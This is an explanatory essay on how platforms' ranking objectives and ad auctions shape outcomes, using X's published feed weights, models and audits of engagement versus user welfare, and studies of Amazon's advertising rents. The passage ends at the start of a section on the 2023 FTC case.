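# Designing objective functions for platforms and markets that serve public purposes

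## What a platform's algorithm maximises

An objective function is the quantity that engineers build an algorithm to maximise or minimise. Internet platforms use objective functions to rank posts in social media feeds, rank products or websites in search results, determine which advertiser wins an auction for a space and what it pays, and set ride-hailing fares. In each case, software computes a number for the available options and picks the option or ordering with the highest number. The number is usually a prediction of engagement, revenue or profit. Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time.

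An objective built for public purposes would replace that number or add something alongside it. What this involves is easiest to see in the feed of X, formerly Twitter, because the company has opened it to inspection. Platforms normally guard their ranking code closely, as eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) notes, but on 13 August 2026 X greatly expanded what it publishes about "For You", its default feed. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the release includes the core ranking code, the filters and the parameters that weight different signals.

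### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When a person opens the app, the system first gathers candidates, meaning posts that might interest them. X draws these from accounts the user follows and from a worldwide pool, from which a retrieval model picks promising posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code that its writer prepared with AI help, puts the pool at a few thousand posts.

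Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each candidate post. The walk-through includes about sixty predictions, covering actions such as liking, replying, reposting, following the author, copying the link, muting, blocking and reporting. A formula combines the predictions into one score per post, and the system sorts the posts by score. Fifty posts pass this stage and 35 reach the screen. The other fifteen are spares, because X checks whether it may show each post only after ranking, and those checks will remove some.

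The system then records how the user reacts. This record shapes the user's next feed and becomes training data for later versions of the model. Most of these signals are by-products of scrolling, but some are deliberate. On Instagram, for example, a user can report a post, and Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* explains that the system will then try to show less content like it.

In this loop, a model can learn only from reactions to posts that an earlier ranking showed to users. X's code partly offsets this limit. It can move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place in the feed, where users may react to it.

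### The value model

The formula in the scoring step is the value model. It is usually a weighted sum:

V = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability that the user takes it)

If each action earns points equal to its weight, V is the number of points the platform can expect from showing this post to this person.

Suppose a platform counts only likes, at weight 1, and replies, at weight 10. A given user has a 5% chance of liking a provocative post and a 10% chance of replying to it. For a practical guide, the chances are 8% and 2%.

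- Provocative post: (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.10) = 1.05
- Practical guide: (1 × 0.08) + (10 × 0.02) = 0.28

The algorithm ranks the provocative post first by a wide margin, although the user is more likely to like the guide. The guide would rank first only if a reply counted for less than 0.375 of a like. This can happen without anyone at the platform deciding that provocation is good, because provoked people reply and the algorithm counts replies.

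X's August weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, had the same ratio as this example. There is some evidence that the live feed behaves in line with the arithmetic. *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (24matins, 2026) describes a study of 715 American X users, which found that the feed tends to promote posts that provoke anger, and that reactions to those posts, especially replies, make them more visible.

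X's formula has many more than two terms, though, and the others can reverse the order. At X's August weights, the provocative post scores 0.525 and the guide 0.14, a gap of 0.385. According to Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with an AI model's help, a tap on "not interested" then carried a weight of −43.2 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). The provocative post would therefore lose its lead if the model predicted that its chance of such a tap was about 0.9 percentage points higher than the guide's. Viewing time can also reverse the order. Each predicted second added 0.004, so on the raw coefficients the guide would overtake if the model expected it to hold the reader a little over 96 seconds longer, though the live model may normalise its predictions in a way that changes this. The time term may come to matter more. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read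 Time* (2026) reports that Musk, X's owner, has outlined models that better predict viewing time and identify the posts people read to the end, but X has not explained how much they will count.

The table gives some of the weights that Mick found in a release from around the start of December 2026.

| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Replying to an original post, where author and user follow each other | 20 |
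| Following the author | 4 |
| Like | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.274 |
| Bookmark | 0 |
| Block | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

These weights are easy to misread. In August some users divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the probability that this viewer will report the post, which is normally tiny, and contains no count of reports or likes. According to comments in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is. If one viewing in ten thousand ends in a report, the report term lowers the score by 0.0234, about as much as 4.7 percentage points of like probability would raise it. Each weight therefore combines a judgement about an action's worth with a correction for its rarity, so X's values are hard to read off the table. For example, a mute has nearly twice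 the negative weight of a block, but there is no obvious reason to consider it nearly twice as bad. Similar confusion arose in 2023, when Twitter first published ranking code. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* points out that the "ranking parameters" accounts passed around then actually belonged to Twitter's search software.

Platforms also adjust the weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed after the 2023 release. In Mick's record, for example, the "not interested" penalty changed four times between August and December. The penalty grew by more than a quarter, but only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight of a like grew faster. By these figures, the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79.

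The weighted sum does not fully determine the final order of posts, because X applies further rules that serve aims the sum leaves out. When an author has several posts, X's code reduces the second to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, with a floor of 25% for later ones. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. A later step trades score against variety so that near-identical posts do not fill the screen. The software that places advertisements can then move posts to keep the ads next to suitable content.

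Every term in the sum is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of researchers and former industry staff, rates a long comment, a completed survey or a purchase as a stronger and less ambiguous proxy for what a user prefers than a like, a click or passive scrolling.

A proxy also gets worse once people optimise for it. Four days after the August release, *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) passed on advice about how to work within the system, and much of Mick's thread is similar advice. X has responded by labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says a labelled post gets no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this rule is live because one switch for it is missing from the public code.

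### Four layers that can disagree

The ranking formula is one of four layers in which a platform can have an objective. The layer beneath it is the training target of the prediction model. Engineers typically train such a model to bring its probabilities as close as possible to what users actually did. This target is not neutral, because someone has to choose which actions the model predicts and whose behaviour it learns from. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, argues that X's political slant now comes from this layer. Earlier versions of the code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts. The newer version leaves selection to a trained model, which has learned that posts with many likes, replies and reposts are likely to interest others, and in the institute's view populist and right-wing accounts win a disproportionate share of such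 reactions. The institute is inferring what a model of this kind would learn, and the published weights are not enough to confirm that inference or rule it out.

The formula is much easier to change than the model. An engineer can edit a weight in a configuration file, and the same predictions produce a different feed. In the two-post example, the guide and the provocation swap positions in the feed while the model's predictions stay the same.

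Who edits the weights, and in which direction, depends on the metrics a company uses to judge its product teams. Moehring and colleagues write that companies reward these teams for short-term gains in usage. If a team cuts the reply weight so that more guides reach the top, and its test shows users opening the app less often that quarter, the team has a reason to undo the change, even if users liked the new feed better. A series of such experiments can gradually reverse a weight that someone chose on principle. The working group therefore wants platforms to publish these metrics as well as the weights, and criticises many attempts at regulation for not addressing the teams' incentives.

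The company's financial goal sits above the team metrics. Investors reward an advertising-funded platform for delivering large audiences to advertisers, and usage is a proxy for that. The four layers form a chain in which the financial goal shapes the team metric, the team metric shapes the weights, and the weights determine which of the model's predictions matter. X's August release disclosed the ranking formula and much of the model, but not bonus schemes or revenue targets, which are not kept in a code repository.

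### Inferring an objective from a design

Engagement is only one objective a platform might pursue. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) take as their benchmark independent advice, which is roughly what an adviser with no stake in the choice would recommend. They contrast it with fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart systematically from that advice.

| Group | Objectives |
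| --- | --- |
| Capturing value now | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more of users' surplus; paid recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Creating value for later | Engagement and retention; shaping how users perceive the options; steering demand to suit operations; making users depend on the company's wider ecosystem; preserving the platform's place as a gateway |
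| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

These objectives matter more when users and sellers cannot easily go elsewhere. Franck and Peitz say a platform has "recommendation power" when it both steers users' choices and controls the visibility that businesses depend on to reach those users. Several objectives in the first group are ways to turn this power into algorithmic attention rents, which a platform earns by directing attention away from the best results it could show.

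Outsiders have to infer a platform's objective from its design, but the same design can serve several objectives. X's code, for example, adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts when the user and the poster follow each other. X may do this because it believes that people value conversations between friends most, because such conversations bring people back the next day, or because they lengthen the session and so make room for more advertisements. The line of code would be identical in all three cases. Franck and Peitz call this distance between a design lever and the objective behind it an inferential gap, and discuss it in terms of counterfactuals, incentives and effects. For the X bonus, that would mean asking what the feed would look like without it, who earns from the difference, and how the difference affects users and posters.

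Users and sellers often cannot tell whether a prominent position reflects relevance, payment, the platform's preference for its own products or some longer-term strategy. Platforms also make design choices about ranking continuously, so an authority has no single act to point to, and Franck and Peitz think this makes abuse harder to police after the event. They look instead to the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which constrains the design of recommendations without regulating recommendation power as such. Of the four layers, the team metrics are probably the best evidence of intent, since they record what the company pays its own people to achieve.

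### Rent, surplus and public purpose

Whether a given objective does harm depends on who gains and who loses by it. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £50 for a lamp that costs the seller £30 to make. The lamp sells on a platform for £42, of which the platform keeps £6. The buyer gains £8, the seller £6 and the platform £6, ignoring its running costs. Total surplus is the sum of the gains from trade to buyers, sellers and the platform, which here is £20.

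Now suppose the platform raises its fee to £10 and the price stays the same. The seller's gain falls to £2, the platform's rises to £10, and total surplus is still £20. If competition between platforms would have held the fee at £4, then £6 of the £10 is economic rent, which is income above what a competitive market would pay, earned by controlling something scarce, in this case places near the top of the search page. An algorithm that maximised total surplus would score the two fees equally, so the division of the surplus matters as well as its size. At a fee of £13, the seller would lose £1 on every lamp and stop selling, and the whole £20 would be lost.

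An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the choice. If the lamp's packaging costs the town £2 to collect, the three parties still share £20 but society gains only £18. A feed can have externalities too, for instance when posts that raise hostility affect people who have never opened the app.

"Public purpose" can mean serving users' considered interests, or what they want on reflection rather than on impulse, which is close to Franck and Peitz's benchmark of independent advice. It can also mean dividing the surplus fairly with the suppliers and workers on the other side of the market, or taking account of effects on third parties. These aims can conflict. A lower fare, for example, helps the passenger but may reduce the driver's pay. Franck and Peitz list welfare and the public interest among the fifteen objectives that can lead a platform away from independent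 advice. This makes sense, because a shopping app could give each customer flawless advice on the cheapest delivery and still treat couriers badly and pollute the streets where vans idle.

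## Why more engagement can leave users worse off

Maximising the time people spend on a platform can work against their considered preferences, because people sometimes stay longer than is good for them. Using engagement as the objective relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of what happens when this assumption fails. The platform in the model is designed only to make its users better off, with no profit motive. It still goes wrong because it can observe what users do but not how much they benefit from it.

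Their analogy is a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would put the bowl somewhere else.

### Two selves and one feed

The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a session:

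- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A session has two phases. While the reflective self still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to the reflective self, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the phases together gives:

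Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The first phase then averages five items and yields a benefit of 2.5. Session length is 5 + p/(1 − p) and net benefit is 2.5 − p/(1 − p), so each item that impulse adds to the session reduces the net benefit by 1.

| p | Items per session | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
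| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 9, if the user came | −1.5, if the user came |

At p = 0.8, the user's reflective self foresees the overrun and decides not to open the app, so actual engagement is zero.

If a platform raises p in small steps and tests each change, sessions lengthen from 5 items towards 7.5 and every test looks like a success, until one more step makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing that varies, the value of p that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit. Their formula for that value is 1 − W/((v − W)/(1 − q) + W). With the numbers above it gives 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.714, which matches the table. They compare this user to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

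This model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it assumes that users predict their own sessions correctly on average. Someone who underestimates the overrun would keep opening the app at p = 0.8 and lose 1.5 each time. The model also leaves out habit, since p stays the same however much a person has scrolled before. The platform in the model leaves users worse off than a better feed would, but never worse off on average than they would be without it, because they stay away whenever they expect a loss.

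### When engagement and benefit rise together

Longer sessions can also be a sign of a better product. Suppose the platform keeps p at 0 and finds better posts, which raises q to 0.85 and v to 1.55. Sessions lengthen from 5 items to about 6.7, and net benefit rises from 2.5 to about 3.7. Raising p to 0.625 without improving the posts would have lengthened sessions by the same amount, but net benefit would have fallen to about 0.8. The platform could not tell from session length alone which change it had made.

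In practice, gripping posts may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to p. Net benefit then climbs from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.86, where sessions are longest at nearly 11 items. Removing everything that appeals to impulse would also be a mistake here, though a smaller one than maximising engagement.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging feed differs from the most beneficial one, the most engaging feed must have a higher p, a higher q with a lower v, or both. A higher q with a lower v means that the feed holds the user's genuine interest for longer but gives less per item. The second can happen without any impulse. For example, a person with perfect self-control will keep watching a repair tutorial split into ten videos, even though one short video would do. With p at 0, raising q to 0.9 and lowering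 v to 1.2 doubles the session to ten items and cuts the benefit from 2.5 to 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a converse result, which explains why engagement can work well as an objective. If no available content has a high p and all of it has about the same value per item, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit. Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, every v lies within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best feed for the user would produce sessions of five items. Their bound then limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 0.28, against a best possible benefit of around 2.5. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. A feed that mixes celebrity gossip, friends' news and lectures probably fails the equal-value condition, whatever its p.

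### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied whether Twitter's feed matched what its users wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't see them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two lists mixed together in random order.

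The key question was whether, when they used Twitter, participants wanted to be shown tweets like the one they were rating. The researchers call their answers ("yes", "indifferent" or "no") stated preferences. They expressed differences between the two lists in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much participants' average ratings of the chronological list varied.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. But people rated its tweets only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 SD, and rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Overlap between the two lists dilutes these differences. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both, according to the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023).

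The ranking favoured emotional tweets in general, and angry ones most. The political tweets it selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list (0.75 SD), and readers felt more anger (0.37 SD). Across all tweets, the ranking also selected more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and readers felt worse about that side after reading them (0.17 SD). But readers also felt a little happier (0.12 SD).

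People in the audit engaged with political posts that they said they would rather not see, which fits the two-selves model but does not prove it. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers, partly because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. A user who enjoys a political fight, for example, might not admit it. The sample was also younger and leaned more Democratic than Twitter's American users as a whole. The audit compared feeds at one moment, so it cannot show whether the feelings last.

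Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each person by picking the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty already collected. This list contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, but almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the person's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed built on survey answers can therefore have its own faults, even when it gives people what they ask for.

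A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how the gap arises. This is the study of 715 American X users that 24matins reported on. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked participants about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others or independence, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts in their feeds. They then correlated each person's ranking of values with the values in their feed. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and −1 a perfect reversal.

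Posts from accounts that users chose to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that the algorithm tended to promote among those posts were slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

Epstein and colleagues trace this to the kinds of engagement that X counts. The posts people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The researchers suspect a loop in which people reply to posts that offend them, the model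 learns to predict those replies, and the feed shows more such posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, lowering the weight on replies would remove part of the mismatch while keeping engagement as the objective.

### When the platform sells attention

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform tries to serve its users but lacks information. Chen, Li and Preuss (2025), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, study the opposite case, a platform that knows every viewer's interests and the quality of every post but aims to maximize advertising sales. This platform still shows people posts that do not interest them.

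In this model, the platform has to keep both viewers and creators willing to take part. Viewers stop reading the feed if it isn't worth the effort, so the platform must mix good posts in with the advertisements. Creators make good posts only if they get enough attention in return, so the platform uses viewers' attention to reward creators as well as selling it to advertisers.

A simplified example shows why popular posts spread too far. Suppose 900 viewers care only about cooking and 100 only about chess. The platform replaces one advertisement in each chess fan's feed with a video by a talented cook, so it loses 100 advertisement showings. The larger audience leads the cook to put more work into the videos. If they improve enough for each cooking fan to tolerate one more advertisement, the platform gains 900 showings. Promoting a chess video to the cooking fans in the same way would lose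 900 showings and gain at most 100. So the cook goes viral, and the chess fans get a worse feed.

In the full model, the most profitable algorithm sorts creators by ability. It shuts out the least able and shows middling creators only to people interested in their topic. The most able reach everyone, especially if their topic is popular. This algorithm leads viewers to spend more time on the platform, and middling creators to work harder, than would maximise the welfare of viewers and creators.

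Paying creators in money can remove the irrelevant posts. Suppose the cook values each extra view at 1p and an advertisement earns the platform 3p per showing. Instead of showing the video to 100 uninterested chess fans, the platform can pay the cook £1 and sell those slots to advertisers for £3, a gain of £2. If each advertisement earned only half a penny, the slots would bring in 50p, and it would be cheaper to reward the cook by showing the chess fans the video. Chen and colleagues find that payments eliminate irrelevant posts if, and only if, advertising is lucrative enough relative to the value that creators place on attention. YouTube has paid creators for years, and TikTok has experimented with it.

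The model probably overstates the harm from viral posts, because it gives each viewer exactly one interest, so a chess fan cannot discover a liking for cooking. It also describes a monopoly, so viewers cannot switch to a rival with fewer advertisements. But it does show that better knowledge of what users want would not be enough to solve the problem, because a company can measure its users' interests perfectly and still find it profitable to ignore them.

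### Using a product one wishes did not exist

In both models, people who use the platform are at least as well off as they would be if it did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) question this in *Product market traps in social media*. A person may join a platform only because everyone else has, even though they would prefer that nobody used it. The researchers call this a product market trap.

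The researchers tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students and real money. Participants stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They knew they might later receive a randomly chosen offer, but only if their answers implied they would accept it, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers then asked how the sum would change if other students at their university were also being asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what participants would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university, including themselves, to deactivate. The table shows the average answers of current users.

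| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user quits while others are also asked to quit | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

A standard estimate of consumer benefit would use only the first row and value TikTok at $55 a month for its average user. That figure measures the gain over being the one person left out, a harm that the app itself creates. On these averages, a student who quit TikTok alone would be about $79 worse off ($55 plus $24) than if nobody on campus had it.

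The two-selves model can also describe this effect if W, the value of time spent elsewhere, varies. Kleinberg and colleagues hold W fixed, but an evening offline is worth less when all of a person's friends are online, so each new user can lower W for everybody else. A student with no impulsive self, for whom q is 0.8 and each item is worth 0.9, stays away if W is 1. If W falls to 0.7 because others have joined, the student joins too and appears to gain 1 unit per session, but is half a unit worse off than before the app arrived.

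Users' explanations support this reading. Among those who wanted the app gone but kept using it, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users said their main reason was fear of missing out. The researchers also asked about map apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or phones. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without map apps, compared with 57% of all participants for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

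The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average sum is small and slightly fewer than half of users (46%) put a negative value on the app. Even for TikTok, the results depend somewhat on the measure: 60% of users put a negative value on it when money was at stake, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Students also may not have taken the campus-wide offer entirely seriously. The earlier paper, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), explains that the offer would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and that participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. But those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, which suggests that doubt made the trap look smaller than it is. College students are also unusually heavy users, and Bursztyn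 and colleagues expect the amounts to differ in other groups.

Engagement data doesn't reveal this kind of trap, because trapped users open the app as often as happy ones. Asking people whether they liked each post wouldn't reveal it either, because a student can enjoy every video and still wish the whole campus would stop watching.

### What engagement still gets right

Engagement is still a useful signal. In a Stanford (2026) news story, Epstein gives the usual reason for relying on it, which is that it is easy to measure. It is also informative. In his team's data, likes and reposts tracked people's values about as well as the accounts they chose to follow did. In the Twitter audit, the engagement ranking did slightly better overall than the chronological one. Milli and colleagues point out that critics of engagement ranking typically want to keep the engagement data but give more weight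 to what users say.

Researchers have measured benefits from personalisation built on such data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) models the choices of two million American Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. It estimates that viewing would fall by 12% if Netflix recommended the same popular titles to everyone, and by 16% if it recommended titles at random. Returning to the kind of personalisation Netflix used a decade ago would reduce viewing by 4%. Both the popularity ranking and the older method would also narrow the range of titles people watch. These figures come from simulations, but the model predicted fairly well how viewers switched between titles in a randomised experiment.

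Netflix seems to get these results mainly by matching titles to users, rather than through exposure alone. Showing a title to an average user triples the chance that the user watches it, but the users who actually receive the recommendation are much more likely still to watch. Exposure alone explains only 7% of the difference between them and average users who do not receive it. Tastes they already had explain 51%, and the other 42% comes from Netflix choosing the people whom a recommendation would sway most. Moderately popular titles gain the most, because they appeal strongly to a particular group that has to find them.

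That study still measures engagement, so it doesn't show whether viewers are better off. A 12% rise could come from a higher v or a higher p. Most of the team worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. They decline to make precise claims about the value to users, though they argue that engagement and variety are associated with long-term satisfaction. Better evidence on welfare comes from shopping. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) summarise a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which found that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a single bestseller list, though some gained more than others. People about to spend money probably choose more deliberately than people scrolling a free feed, so the result may not carry over to social media.

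Behavioural data can even help expose the overrun if a platform looks beyond session length. In the example with v at 1.5 and q at 0.8, if W varies evenly across users from 0.5 to 1.5, a p of 0.5 means that the 75% of users with a W of up to 1.25 visit, and their sessions average 6 items. When p rises to 0.8, sessions average 9 items, but only the 33% of users with a W below about 0.83 still visit. Average session length has risen by half, while total use has fallen by a third. A team that measures only active users' sessions would mistake this for an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend also tracking how many people visit and what happens when the app suggests a break. If many users leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there.

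The chronological feed, which critics often propose as the neutral alternative, rewards whoever posts most. If a user follows 50 accounts, and 49 of them post once a day while the other posts 51 times, that one account fills just over half the feed. A friend's news from the morning can be far down the page by evening. Algorithms also still influence chronological feeds, because people tend to follow accounts that a ranking has already shown them, as Milli and colleagues note.

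Platforms can also choose feeds that are neither engagement-based nor chronological. Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment that compared both with a third design, which demoted "super-posters" and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to lead to constructive conversation. The third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform.

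## How ranking and advertising auctions extract rent

A platform's conflict of interest is easier to measure on a search page than in a feed, because a search page usually contains two rankings. The organic ranking is the order in which the platform's own relevance system would put the results. The other ranking comes from an auction in which sellers bid for places on the page. When an advertisement appears above a product that the relevance system rates more highly, outsiders can compare the two. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato (2024) built a theory of economic rent on that comparison in *Algorithmic attention rents*.

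### From scarce attention to rent

The theory starts from the social scientist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Amazon lists hundreds of millions of products, but a person who searches for a desk lamp will look at perhaps a dozen, chosen by Amazon's software.

Shoppers mostly accept the platform's ranking, because checking it would take effort and the top results have usually been good. O'Reilly and colleagues cite an analysis of more than four million Google results pages, in which the first three organic results drew over 54% of clicks and fewer than 1% of users went to the second page. The consultancy Feedvisor reported in 2022 that 32% of Amazon shoppers bought the first product listed.

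Platforms earn this trust while they are growing. Google, for example, patented a method that counts a click as a success if the user does not come straight back to try another result. Once a platform dominates its market, it can let its results get worse without losing many users, because a rival would need similar numbers of sellers and shoppers, and similar amounts of data, to match it. Amazon Prime's free delivery also discourages people from shopping around, and Amazon's contracts with sellers make lower prices elsewhere unlikely.

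People who rely on a ranking to tell them which products are good may keep clicking on the top results after those results have got worse. A common view is that a platform with bad results will lose its customers because they can easily switch to a competitor. *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024) argues that this view assumes shoppers are well informed and can search with almost no effort.

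The platform makes money from this by selling prominent places. Suppose the £42 lamp from earlier, on which the seller gains £6, ranks first on merit until a competitor pays to appear above it. To get back to the top, the lamp's seller buys an advertisement at 12p a click. One click in 30 leads to a sale, so each sale now costs £3.60 in advertising. The lamp is back in first place and the same people buy it, but on each sale the seller gains only £2.40 and the platform gains an extra £3.60. Actual costs can be much higher. O'Reilly and colleagues quote an industry estimate that Amazon sellers spend 30 cents on advertising for every dollar of sales the advertising brings in.

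In this theory, the platform extracts rent from both shoppers, who lose time or end up with a poorer product, and sellers, who pay for visibility they used to earn through price and quality. O'Reilly and colleagues identify the rent by how far the displayed results depart from the best results the platform could have shown, using the organic ranking to represent those best results.

### What the researchers measured on Amazon

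In a companion study, the same three researchers and a colleague analysed more than 2,000 product searches on Amazon, focusing on the three most-clicked products in each. When a product appeared both as an advertisement and as an organic result, they compared its two positions. Advertising typically moved a product up 5 to 50 places, with a median of 17.

The most-clicked advertised products cost about 17% more than the most-clicked organic ones ($19.30 against $16.50). They also had an organic rank of 4 instead of 3. The researchers describe this as one-third less relevant, but a difference of one place could be trivial or large depending on how good the two products are. The price gap is also hard to interpret. Advertised products may cost more because they are better, or because sellers with high profit margins can afford more advertising.

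A product among the ten least relevant was as likely to attract clicks in one of the most prominent places on the screen as one of the five most relevant products was in an average place. Shoppers also responded less to price and relevance in the five most prominent places, four of which were typically advertisements. The researchers estimated these effects from existing pages rather than by placing products at random, so unmeasured differences between products may explain part of them.

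Advertisements also take up much of the page. O'Reilly and colleagues cite the research firm Marketplace Pulse, which found that only four of the first 20 products in an Amazon search were organic results. Most of the advertisements duplicate an organic listing on the same page. A shopper who clicks on a duplicate gets the same product, but the seller pays for a click that the organic listing might have brought for free. The duplicate also takes a place that could have gone to another product.

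### How an objective changes an auction

The price of an ad slot depends on what the auction's designer tries to maximise. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Because winners' own bids do not set the price they pay, advertisers do best by bidding exactly what the slot is worth to them.

If two advertisers each have a value for the place that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the higher value averages 0.667 and the lower averages 0.333. The auction therefore creates an average total surplus of 0.667. The platform collects 0.333 as revenue, and the winner keeps the other 0.333.

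Now the platform sets a reserve price of 0.5, the minimum a bidder must pay to win.

- With a probability of one quarter, both values are below 0.5. Nobody wins and the platform earns nothing.
- With a probability of one half, exactly one value is above 0.5. That advertiser pays 0.5, which adds 0.25 to average revenue.
- With a probability of one quarter, both values are above 0.5. The lower one averages 0.667, which adds 0.167.

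Revenue rises to 0.417. Total surplus falls to 0.583, because in a quarter of the auctions the place goes unsold although somebody wanted it. For any reserve price r, the formulas are:

Revenue = 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³

Total surplus = (2/3)(1 − r³)

Revenue is highest when the reserve r is 0.5, and total surplus is highest when r is 0. A designer could also choose a reserve in between, for example by maximising revenue plus half of the advertisers' gain. The half is a welfare weight, which sets how much one group's gain counts relative to another's. With that weight, the best reserve is one-third.

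| What the designer maximises | Best reserve | Revenue | Advertisers' gain | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total surplus | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Revenue plus half of advertisers' gain | 0.333 | 0.395 | 0.247 | 0.642 |
| Revenue | 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.583 |

Moving from the first objective to the last costs advertisers 0.167, but the platform gains only half of that. The intermediate objective gives the platform about three-quarters of the extra revenue with less than a third of the lost surplus. These figures leave out shoppers, who may prefer an organic result to either advertisement.

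### The 2023 case over irrelevant advertisements

The first of two American lawsuits about Amazon's advertising focuses on shoppers. In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon, alleging that it was an illegal monopolist. Part of the complaint concerns advertisements with little or no relevance to the shopper's search, which Amazon called "defects".

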